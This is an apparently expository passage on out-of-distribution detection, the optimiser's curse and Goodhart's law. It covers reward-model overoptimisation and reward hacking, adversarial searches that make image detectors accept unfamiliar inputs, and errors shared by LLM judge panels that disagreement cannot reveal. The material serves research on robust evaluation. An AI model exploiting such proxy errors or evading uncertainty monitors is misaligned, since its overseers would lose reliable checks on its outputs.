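With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and all batches of ten, but only about 20% of batches of 150 CIFAR-100 photographs. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 images had an average log density closer to the expected value than new faces did, so no threshold could have worked. The test is also limited by its reliance on batches because, as Kirichenko and colleagues point out, inputs in practice rarely come in groups that are all familiar or all unfamiliar.

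### Comparing two densities

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide an input's density under the original model by its density under a second model, which is meant to capture only background. The score is the log of this ratio, and a low score suggests an unfamiliar input. They train the second model on the same data, but with a random share of the values replaced, typically 10–20%. This destroys the shapes but leaves general statistics, such as the amount of empty space, roughly intact.

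Suppose a house number has a log density of −5,000 under the main model and −5,010 under the background model, while a CIFAR-10 photograph has log densities of −7,400 and −7,500. The house number ranks higher under the main model alone, but subtracting the background log density gives 10 for the house number and 100 for the photograph, so the photograph then ranks higher.

With PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, and from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against digits. Ren and colleagues also tested DNA fragments, training on ten known classes of bacteria and using classes discovered later as the unfamiliar inputs. The density depended heavily on how many of a fragment's letters were G or C, which is a poor indicator of its class. Here the ratio helped less, raising the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755.

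They chose the amount of noise using other OOD data, and the result depends on whether the noise imitates the right background. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) reports that methods which train a network on perturbed inputs fail on certain OOD datasets. Some newer detectors do not use the density. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes several that flag images reconstructed badly by a diffusion model, a generator that works by removing noise.

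### A perfect density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that a better density model would not solve the problem, because a density depends on how one chooses to describe the inputs. The explanations above all leave open the possibility that it would.

Suppose a factory makes cubes with side lengths x between 0 and 1 cm, and the probability density of x is 2x. The density is then nine times as high for a cube with a 0.9 cm side as for one with a 0.1 cm side. If an engineer records the area of one face, x², instead, the density is the same for every cube. If the engineer records the volume, x³, the density is 2/(3x), which is nine times as high for the 0.1 cm cube as for the 0.9 cm cube. All three measurements contain the same information, but a rule that flags low probability densities would flag small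 cubes when applied to side length, no particular cubes when applied to area, and large cubes when applied to volume.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that for essentially any positive score assigned to the inputs, some invertible change of coordinates makes the density equal to that score. In two or more dimensions, such a change can even swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal input while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality tests have the same problem, since they also use only the density.

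The theorems show that the success of density-based detection depends on an assumption about the coordinates that users rarely state. They don't show that densities of pixels must fail, and nobody designs pixel coordinates to mislead a detector. The argument also requires a density above zero everywhere. If the distributions of photographs and house numbers didn't overlap, a perfect model of photographs would give house numbers a density of zero in any coordinates, and the observed failures would be estimation errors. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the separation is complete, because even slight Gaussian noise on the images would make the two distributions overlap.

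A ratio of two densities does not depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. If the background for the cubes is uniform in side length, the ratio is 2x whether the engineer records sides, areas or volumes. But someone has to choose the background, which amounts to guessing what abnormal inputs look like.

### When detection is learnable

Learning theory addresses whether any method could do without such a guess. A task is learnable in the "probably approximately correct" sense if some algorithm, given enough training examples, will with high probability get as close as desired to the lowest achievable error. In OOD detection, the algorithm is trained only on in-distribution examples but must also do well on OOD inputs at test time.

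Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs is possible only if a single rule can come as close as desired to the lowest possible error on familiar inputs and, at the same time, to the lowest possible error on unfamiliar ones. If a model is trained on photographs of cats and dogs, and some blurred photographs could show either a dog or a fox, no rule can do both. Flagging the blurred photographs causes false alarms on dogs, and accepting them misses foxes. The best compromise depends on how many of them show foxes, and the training photographs contain no information about that.

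Fang and colleagues derive several impossibility theorems from this condition, but note that some of the assumptions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning. Roughly, the stricter definition requires a single number of training examples to be enough in every case, while the weaker one lets the number depend on the case. Under the weaker definition, a user who doesn't know which case applies may not know when the training set is large enough.

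### Abstaining on arbitrary inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee that covers any test inputs, even ones chosen by an adversary with full knowledge of the system. The classifier may decline to answer, but it rarely does so on inputs from the training distribution, and it makes few errors on the test inputs it does answer.

The algorithm's main limitation is that it needs the unlabelled test inputs before it produces the classifier. To see why, suppose the inputs are points on a line, the correct label is "yes" inside one unknown interval and "no" elsewhere, and every training example is a "no". A short "yes" interval could lie in any gap between the training points, and an adversary who knows where it is can put every test input there. Without seeing the test inputs, the algorithm must either abstain in all the gaps, which cover nearly the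 whole line, or risk misclassifying every test input. If it has the test inputs first, it can detect that they cluster in one gap and abstain only there.

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), a follow-up, gives an error rate of at most about √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of examples, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the permitted classifiers can label in every possible way. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, the bound is about 1%. For a large neural network, d can exceed n, which puts the bound above 100% and makes it useless as a guarantee.

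The guarantee also does not limit how often a classifier abstains on unfamiliar inputs, so one that abstained on every design from a search could still satisfy it. If the search then continued against the finished classifier, the new designs would be a new test set, and the algorithm would have to run again.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for any network, however large, and takes three steps:

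1. Set aside labelled examples that played no part in training, and compute a score for each that is high when the prediction is poor, such as 1 minus the probability of the correct label.
2. Choose a threshold from the ranked scores. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, it is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new input, output every label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, for example, the output contains every label whose predicted probability is at least 0.3. The guarantee assumes that the new example and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest (ignoring ties), in which case the output contains the correct label.

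The same ranking can set the threshold for an OOD score so that at most 5% of ordinary inputs raise an alarm. This limits false alarms but not missed detections. Neither guarantee covers a photograph of an aeroplane, because it is not exchangeable with photographs of cats and dogs. A network that gives the aeroplane a 0.97 probability of "dog" will output "dog" alone.

An optimiser breaks exchangeability because it chooses inputs based on their predictions. Suppose a network predicts binding strengths for 100,000 candidate molecules, with intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time. About 10,000 of the true values then lie outside their intervals. A search that keeps the 100 highest predictions tends to select molecules whose strength the network has overestimated, and all 100 could come from those 10,000 without violating the guarantee. Some conformal methods correct for this when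 the selection rule is known.

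## What does selecting the highest prediction do to its error?

Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that the highest of many predictions tends to be an overestimate even if every prediction is unbiased, meaning its error averages to zero. Ordinary noise in the predictions is enough to cause this, even when all the candidates come from the training distribution.

### The optimiser's curse

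Suppose a network predicts the binding strengths of K molecules. Molecule i has a true strength μ_i and a predicted strength V_i. Let w be the molecule with the highest prediction and b the one that truly binds best. Then

$$V_w-\mu_w\;\ge\;V_w-\mu_b\;\ge\;V_b-\mu_b$$

The first step holds because no molecule is truly stronger than b, and the second because no prediction is higher than V_w. The choice of b doesn't depend on the predictions, so the error on the right averages to zero. The winner's error is always at least as large, so its average can't be negative. That average is positive whenever the errors can change which molecule comes first. This proof comes from *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019).

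If candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest prediction is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with 3 candidates, 1.5 with 10, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. For example, if every molecule has a true strength of 5 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest of 1,000 predictions will average about 6.6.

Selecting the highest prediction causes the largest overestimate when the candidates are equally good. When one candidate is clearly better than the rest, it usually has the highest prediction whatever the errors are, and its own prediction is unbiased, so the overestimate is small. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, consider three candidates whose true values are one standard deviation of the error apart. The best candidate has the highest prediction 73% of the time, and the average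 overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 given in the original paper. Errors shared by all the candidates also reduce the effect, because adding the same amount to every prediction doesn't change which is highest.

Although the curse makes the winner's predicted value wrong, the candidate with the highest prediction is still the best one to pick if the errors are equally large for all candidates and nothing else is known about them.

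### An upper bound

The overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply a classical bound to answers that a panel of models has scored. Let the errors e₁ to e_K each average to zero, and let the average of exp(te) be at most exp(t²v/2) for every number t. Normal errors with variance v satisfy this exactly, and the errors need not be independent. For any positive t,

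$$e^{\,t\,\mathbb E[\max_k e_k]}\;\le\;\mathbb E\big[e^{\,t\max_k e_k}\big]\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb E\big[e^{\,t e_k}\big]\;\le\;K e^{\,t^2v/2}$$

The first step uses the convexity of the exponential function, and the second uses the fact that the largest of K positive numbers is no larger than their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives an upper limit of (log K)/t + tv/2 for the average of the largest error. This limit is lowest at t = √(2 log K / v), where it equals

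$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

The winner's error cannot exceed the largest error in the set, so the same bound applies to the winner. With v = 1, the bound is 2.1 for 10 candidates, 3.0 for 100 and 3.7 for 1,000, somewhat above the exact values for normal errors. It is still only 5.3 for a million candidates. Afrin and Shihab also show that the winner's true quality is, on average, below the best candidate's by at most twice this bound.

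### Shrinking predictions towards the average

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each prediction as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior over the candidates' true values. If the prior is normal with mean m and variance τ², and the error is normal with variance σ², the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\mu_i=m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V_i-m)$$

Suppose molecules of some type have an average strength of 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the network's errors also have a standard deviation of 1. A prediction of 8 shrinks to 6.5. This is the average true strength of all molecules with a prediction of 8, so it remains correct for a molecule picked because its prediction was 8. The correction can also change which molecule ranks highest if some predictions are noisier than others. If the error behind the prediction of 8 had a standard deviation of 2, the corrected estimate would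 be 5.6. A molecule with a prediction of 7 and an error standard deviation of 0.5 would then rank higher, with a corrected estimate of 6.6.

The correction is reliable only if the prior and the error model are accurate. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the user would get these distributions. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) offers a version that is less sensitive to a badly chosen prior. But the size of the error must also be right for the chosen candidate. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on ordinary test molecules, but 2 on the unfamiliar molecules that the search selected. With the test figure, the correction lowers a prediction of 8 to 7.4, when it should lower it to 5.6. If the network also tends to overestimate unfamiliar molecules, the estimate would be too high even with the right standard deviation.

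Another apparent remedy is to evaluate the winner with a second model, trained on separate data so that its noise did not influence the choice. This works if the second model is unbiased for the chosen candidates. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that it can fail even when the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated on past data. Limits that keep a model from fitting noise also introduce small biases, which may hardly matter on past data but become large on the cases that a new decision rule produces. A second model of the same kind can share these biases.

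Bastani and colleagues simulated the placement of refugees in cities, with data designed so that no rule could improve on random placement. The standard evaluation still reported employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for the real problem range from 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that this kind of evaluation could have produced such figures without any gain, but it doesn't show that the real gains are zero.

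### When the search changes the region

The biases in the refugee simulation grew because the decision rule moved the model away from the cases it had learned from. This is a different problem from picking the luckiest of many noisy predictions, although people often refer to both as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants:

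- **Regressional:** the proxy equals the true objective plus noise, and selection favours the noise. This is the optimiser's curse.
- **Extremal:** the search reaches a region where the relationship between proxy and objective no longer holds. In a training set of small molecules, larger ones might bind more strongly, so a search for high predictions proposes molecules too large to fit the protein.
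- **Causal:** the proxy and the objective share a cause, so raising the proxy directly does nothing for the objective. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answers that are long because they are informative, where extra length alone adds no quality.
- **Adversarial:** another agent with its own goals manipulates the proxy.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant of Goodhart's law seems remote from what Goodhart described, and that the adversarial variant is too broad to be useful. But the difference between regressional and extremal failure matters for choosing a remedy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers regressional failure the easiest to overcome, because Bayesian shrinkage addresses it, and compares extremal failure to extrapolating beyond the data. Shrinkage can help with extremal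 failure only if the error model already includes the change in behaviour.

John Wentworth points out in a comment on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that if a proxy is within ε of the true objective for every possible input, the input with the highest proxy score is at most 2ε worse than the best input. This is because the proxy can overrate the first by at most ε and underrate the second by at most ε. Searching harder cannot push the loss above 2ε, so serious failures require a region where the proxy is badly wrong, which a low average error on test data does not rule out.

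### Gradient search and policy training

A search over fixed candidates can only find errors already among them, whereas gradient search creates new candidates in response to the network's output. The gradient of a proxy is the gradient of the true objective plus the gradient of the error, so each step upwards tends to increase both the true objective and the error. In an image with 3,072 values, a small step in a random direction typically changes the error by only 1/√3,072, or about 1/55, as much as a step of the same size in the direction that increases the error fastest. This helps explain why Hein and colleagues needed only small changes to the pixels to find confident predictions on noise.

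Afrin and Shihab's bound also covers searches that use earlier results to choose the next candidate, but only if the next candidate's error, given those results, still has an average of zero and the same limit on its spread. A search that follows the error's gradient will generally violate this condition.

Policy training changes the probabilities with which a model produces actions or answers. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains geometrically how this can first raise and then lower the true reward. Each policy corresponds to a point in a region with flat sides, and the proxy reward and the true reward each increase steadily in their own direction. If these directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction through the interior also raises the true reward. At the boundary, the path must turn, and the only direction that still raises the proxy may lower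 the true reward.

Suppose a system can divide at most 10 units of effort between the accuracy a and the polish b of its answers. The true reward is 2a + b, while the proxy is a + 2b. The system starts from zero and follows the proxy's gradient, so it adds two units of polish for each unit of accuracy. It reaches the limit at a = 3.3 and b = 6.7, with a true reward of 13.3. The proxy can then rise only if the system gives up accuracy for polish. At a = 0 and b = 10, the proxy has risen from 16.7 to its maximum of 20, and the true reward has fallen to 10.

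The geometry is exact for problems with finitely many states and actions, but training a large language model doesn't follow this path in practice. The geometric account also includes no noise or unfamiliar inputs, so the decline comes entirely from the limit on effort and the proxy's wrong weights.

### Measuring the pressure

The number of candidates measures optimisation pressure in a search over samples, but policy training has no such number. The KL divergence from the starting policy applies to both. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Let q be the share of the starting policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a random answer, q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, it has density nq^(n−1), and the average of log q is −1/n. The KL divergence is therefore

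$$\mathbb E\big[\log(n\,q^{\,n-1})\big]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

if no two answers tie. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The best of 10 has a divergence of 1.4 nats and the best of 1,000 has 5.9. A policy trained to a divergence of 50 nats has moved as far from its starting point as the best of about 10²² samples, although the two need not produce similar answers.

### Why the tails of the error matter

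Whether harder selection still improves true quality depends on how common very large errors are. The table compares two cases in which true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are independent of it. In the first, the errors have the same normal distribution. In the second, 999 in 1,000 candidates have no error, and the rest have huge positive errors that vary so much that the candidate with the largest error wins.

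| Candidates | KL divergence in nats | Winner's true quality, normal errors | Winner's true quality, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With normally distributed errors, half of the winner's score is error, but its true quality keeps rising as the number of candidates grows. With rare huge errors, selection works better at first and then becomes useless, because a faulty candidate almost always wins. A test on 500 random candidates would have a 61% chance of including no faulty ones.

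*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct), and light-tailed otherwise. The proofs assume that the error is independent of true quality and that picks are made at random from all candidates scoring above a threshold, as when a quantiliser chooses from a top fraction. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average quality of the picks approaches the population average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential, as with normal errors, average quality rises without limit, provided quality has no upper limit.

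Limiting the KL divergence does not remove the problem. Training on a reward model usually includes a penalty on this divergence, which is meant to stop the policy from drifting away from the original model and exploiting the reward model's weaknesses (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Suppose that, before training, the probability that an answer scores above t is 1/t³. A policy that gives scores above 1,000 to 1% of its answers raises the average score by about 10 or more, at a divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead gives scores above a million to one answer in 100,000, the gain is at least as large and the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score with a finite average, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy's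 average quality is almost the same as before training. With normally distributed scores, achieving the same gain this way would require an ever larger divergence as t grows.

This theorem holds even when the error depends on quality, but it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that training may well produce a different policy, and that a bounded reward function rules out this failure.

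The optimistic result depends more on independence. In a counterexample from the same paper, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but it has a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1 and is always zero otherwise. A score of 20 still almost always belongs to a candidate with quality below 1, because an error of about ten standard deviations is far more likely than a quality of 20.

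Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. The larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 answers from a language model. A search for high-scoring strings found none that would raise the average score much with little divergence. Using the best string for 1% of answers would raise the average by less than 0.03 at a divergence of 13 nats. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, although no search can cover all possible strings. Gao and colleagues had nevertheless found that true quality fell when they optimised reward models hard enough, and Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the errors depend on quality.

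## Does search defeat the uncertainty signal itself?

Ensemble disagreement or an OOD score might warn an engineer that a search has exploited a network's errors. A common objection is that the search will end up where this warning fails. That depends on whether the search uses the uncertainty signal.

### Two versions of the argument

In the weaker version of the argument, the search uses only the proxy, so it tends to pick candidates that the proxy overrates. That doesn't show whether the uncertainty signal is wrong for those candidates. Suppose 1,000 molecules all have a true binding strength of 5, and the network's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for 900 familiar molecules and 2 for 100 unfamiliar ones. The highest prediction will be about 6.6 among the familiar molecules and about 10 among the unfamiliar ones, so the search will almost always pick an unfamiliar molecule. If an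 ensemble's predictions disagree more for unfamiliar molecules, they will also disagree for the one picked, and anyone who checks will see the warning.

In the stronger version, the search uses the signal. It may maximise the prediction minus a penalty for uncertainty, or discard all flagged candidates and take the best of the rest. Write the prediction as the true value f(x) plus an error e(x), and let u(x) be the uncertainty signal and β the size of the penalty. The search then maximises

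$$f(x)+e(x)-\beta\,u(x)$$

An overestimate helps a candidate only to the extent that e(x) exceeds βu(x), so the search favours large errors where the uncertainty signal is weak. In the example, the penalty would rule out most of the 100 unfamiliar molecules. But if the ensemble's members all happen to overrate one of them by 4, their agreement will keep its penalty small, and it will probably win. Only this stronger version implies that a search ends where the signal is weakest relative to the error.

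People can turn the weaker case into the stronger one without adding an explicit penalty. An engineer who repeats a search, discarding flagged results until none are flagged, also selects for errors that the signal misses. The two cases coincide when the proxy is the network's own confidence, because raising the score then lowers the stated uncertainty. Nguyen and colleagues' search for images with high class probabilities was an example. Detection by maximum softmax probability (MSP) could not have flagged an image that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

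### A detector that misses five bad candidates in a hundred

Suppose a search considers 10,000 candidates, of which 100 are bad, and the proxy scores every bad candidate above every good one. A detector flags 95 of the bad candidates and none of the good ones. This would be an excellent benchmark result, with an AUROC of at least 0.95. Only 5 of the 9,905 unflagged candidates are bad, or about 1 in 2,000. But the highest-scoring unflagged candidate is still bad, because the 5 that the detector missed outscore all the good ones.

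A detection rate is an average over bad candidates, but the outcome of this search depends on whether the detector misses any of them. If misses are independent, the chance of catching all 100 is 0.6% at a detection rate of 95%, 37% at 99% and 90% at 99.9%. In a larger search with a million candidates, 10,000 of them bad, even a 99.9% detection rate gives less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of catching them all.

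The example assumes that bad candidates have the highest scores. If their scores were distributed like those of the good candidates, the highest-scoring unflagged candidate would be bad only about once in 2,000 searches, as expected from the average. An average detection rate is therefore a poor guide to the top of the ranking unless we also know how the proxy scores the candidates that the detector misses.

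### Searches aimed at image detectors

Researchers have directly tested what happens when a search targets the uncertainty signal in image detectors. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in their survey of this work, *Out-of-Distribution Data*, distinguish small alterations that make a classifier give the wrong label from those that make an OOD detector misjudge whether an image is familiar. The experiments limit how much any pixel may change, usually to 1/255 or 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 1/255 is one brightness level in an ordinary image file.

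Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, altered images by at most 1/255 to make familiar ones look unfamiliar to the detector and unfamiliar ones look familiar. The table gives AUROCs averaged over six unfamiliar image sets.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, altered | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
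| MSP | 0.916 | 0.103 | 0.719 | 0.024 |
| ODIN | 0.939 | 0.285 | 0.836 | 0.210 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.885 | 0.325 | 0.709 | 0.179 |
| Outlier exposure with ODIN | 0.986 | 0.343 | 0.901 | 0.200 |
| ALOE with ODIN | 0.986 | 0.927 | 0.858 | 0.666 |

For outlier exposure with ODIN, the best standard detector on CIFAR-10, the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar rose from 4% to 99% when the images were altered. Chen and colleagues' own method, ALOE, extends outlier exposure. At each training step, it searches for the worst small alteration of both the familiar images and the outliers, then trains on the results. ALOE restored most of the lost performance on CIFAR-10 but much less on CIFAR-100. When the familiar images were traffic signs, which look very different from the unfamiliar photographs, MSP still reached 0.733 on altered images and ALOE with ODIN reached 0.990.

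Larger alterations undid much of this progress. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) retrained earlier defences for a limit of 8/255 and tested them at that limit. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and both familiar and unfamiliar images altered, every earlier method in its main comparison scored below chance, the best at 0.415. The score for ALOE with MSP fell from 0.843 to 0.287. The paper's own method trains a separate network to tell familiar features from unfamiliar ones, using altered real images and generated features. Its score fell from 0.943 to 0.693 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.877 to 0.553 on CIFAR-100.

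A search for designs changes only the candidates, so the results with only the unfamiliar images altered are more relevant. In that test, Azizmalayeri and colleagues' method still had an AUROC of 0.862 on CIFAR-10 and 0.739 on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer had the highest AUROC on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 0.995, but fell to 0.495.

Detectors built on strong pretrained networks are also vulnerable. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) altered 128 CIFAR-10 photographs by up to 1/255 so that detectors for CIFAR-100 would accept them. With a large vision transformer, the AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.275 for MSP, from 0.980 to 0.413 for the Mahalanobis distance and from 0.971 to 0.718 for the relative Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC of a detector based on CLIP, which matches images with class names, fell from 0.947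 to below 0.1.

Two of Fort's comparisons suggest what limits the damage. He averaged the Mahalanobis scores of two networks and ran the search against the average, which left an AUROC of 0.687, compared with 0.561 and 0.549 for the networks separately. He also restricted the search to the original 32 by 32 pixel images, before they were enlarged to 384 by 384 for the network. The enlarged images have 144 times as many values for the search to change. With the same limit on the change to each pixel, the AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance was 0.931 when the search changed the original images and 0.413 when it changed the enlarged ones.

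How much a detector degrades also depends on what the search targets. Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered familiar images to fool either their classifier or their detector. The detector's AUROC was 0.943 on unaltered images, 0.918 when the classifier was the target and 0.837 when the detector was. For an earlier defence, the gap between the two attacks was larger, with AUROCs of 0.813 and 0.544 respectively. Alterations computed against other detectors also had little effect on their own method, which kept an AUROC of at least 0.865. So a detector can remain useful when the search targets something else, at least after robust training.

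But the uncertainty signal may also miss the errors that such a search creates. Chen and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images to fool the classifier, without trying to evade the detectors. At thresholds that flag 5% of ordinary images, the detectors flagged between 4% and 13% of the altered ones. Chen and colleagues consider this correct, because an imperceptibly altered photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat. For someone who wants to know whether the predicted label is wrong, however, the signal is nearly useless here.

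More recent work has not removed the vulnerability. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested detectors that have no protection against such searches. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, one of the better detectors still accepted 68.4% of unfamiliar ones under attack. A failed search does not prove that a detector is safe, because some defences only make the gradient uninformative. A gradient search then fails even though harmful alterations exist nearby. The evaluation of *HALO* (2025), another robust detector, therefore also included attacks that do not use its gradients.

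All these searches were deliberate attacks, not attempts to find a better molecule or answer. They show that the uncertainty signal can fail on images very close to ordinary ones and that a gradient search can find these images, but not how often a search for good designs would run into such failures.

### Errors that ensemble members share

For ensembles, it is possible to say exactly which errors the signal misses. Afrin and Shihab study judges, which are models that score a language model's answers. Suppose judge j's error on an answer is c + u_j, where c is an error that all the judges share and u_j is specific to that judge. All these parts average zero and are independent of one another. Let D be the average squared distance between the individual scores and their mean. For J judges,

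$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean})=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb E[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

The shared error c appears only in the first formula, because adding c to every score shifts the mean but not the distances from it. Disagreement therefore cannot be used to detect c.

If four judges' errors each have a variance of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the shared part of the error has a variance of 0.5, and so does each judge's own part. The variance of the mean's error is then 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625. With a hundred such judges, the variance would still be 0.505. The next table gives results for different correlations, and its last column shows how many independent judges would give an equally accurate average.

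| Correlation | Variance of the mean's error | Average disagreement D | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 1.1 |

As the correlation rises, the judges agree more but their average becomes less reliable, so someone who picked the panel by lowest disagreement alone would get the least reliable one.

If the errors in this model are normally distributed, the error of the mean is statistically independent of the disagreement, so a search that selects only on the mean score does not change the average disagreement. Picking the highest mean score from 1,000 equally good answers produces an overestimate of about 2.6, four fifths of which comes from errors the judges share. The judges' average disagreement about the winner is still 0.375, the same as for an answer picked at random, so it gives no warning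 of the overestimate. In the earlier example with molecules, disagreement rose because the errors were larger for some candidates than for others.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can recover the judges' shared error. Suppose four judges each give an answer 8 points. The scores would be the same whether its true quality is 8 and nobody made an error, or its true quality is 5 and all four overrated it by 3. In general, subtracting any amount from an answer's true quality and adding it to every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. Telling these cases apart takes outside evidence, such as an exact check of the answer, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

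When the outside evidence comes from another learned judge, noise in that judge's scores is indistinguishable from an error shared by all the others. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, a reference score with a noise variance of 1 raised the estimate to 1.626. Using two reference scores with independent errors gave an estimate of 0.623. But when Afrin and Shihab compared two real reward models as references, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so it is unclear which model to trust.

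In one audit of real models, a panel of four judges from three model families was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. The audit measured the judges' errors against a fifth learned model, so the true figure could be higher if that model's noise was counted as error the judges shared, or lower if the model shared some of their errors. Going from one judge to four reduced the overestimate for the answer chosen as the best of 32 from 1.19 to 0.80 with one answer-writing model, and from 1.27 to 0.69 with another. The gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best available one fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

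A separate audit compared ways of combining five judges' scores on 120 mathematics problems whose answers could be checked exactly. The alternatives to the plain mean included taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement and using weights based on the estimated errors. None of them made a detectable difference to how often the selected answer was correct. Combining all five judges raised that rate by 2.8 percentage points over single judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

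Both audits were small. The model that wrote the mathematics answers was correct only 3% of the time, and the plain mean selected a correct answer for about 10% of the problems, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit from penalising disagreement. Afrin and Shihab also derived a bound on the winner's error that one can estimate from checked answers. With 80 pairs of answers, the bound was too loose to be useful, and they calculate that a useful one would need about 100,000. The audits support the account of shared error but don't show that penalties for disagreement fail in general. As further evidence of shared error, Afrin and Shihab cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who found in 2023 that all members of a reward-model ensemble have some errors in common.

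### A guarantee for pessimistic search

There is a good reply to the argument that search defeats the signal. Pessimism means maximising the prediction minus a penalty for uncertainty, and it has a guarantee if the penalty is large enough. Let f be the true value and f̂ the prediction, and suppose that they never differ by more than U(x). Let x* be the truly best candidate and x̂ the one that maximises f̂ − U. Then

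$$f(\hat x)\;\ge\;\hat f(\hat x)-U(\hat x)\;\ge\;\hat f(x^*)-U(x^*)\;\ge\;f(x^*)-2U(x^*)$$

The outer steps use the bound on the error, and the middle one holds because x̂ has the highest penalised prediction. The true value of x̂ is therefore at most 2U(x*) below that of the best candidate, x*, however hard we search. U can be very large in unfamiliar regions without weakening this guarantee, as long as it is small at x*. For example, if the best molecule has a true strength of 9 and U is 1 there, the molecule chosen by the penalised search has a true strength of at least 7.

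The search in this proof favours errors that the penalty underestimates, as the stronger version of the argument claims, but no error is larger than U. If the best candidate lies far from the data, U(x*) is large and the guarantee allows a poor result, but the loss comes from caution rather than the exploitation of errors.

The bound must hold at every point the search considers, because the first step applies it at x̂, and nobody knows in advance which candidate that will be. Suppose U bounds the error for all but one of a million molecules, and that one has a predicted strength of 12, a true strength of 5 and a U of 2. Its penalised prediction is 10. None of the others can score above its true strength, which is at most 9, so the search picks the exception. In general, if some errors exceed U by as much as δ, the loss can reach 2U(x*) + δ, where δ depends on the worst candidate in the search,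 not the average one.

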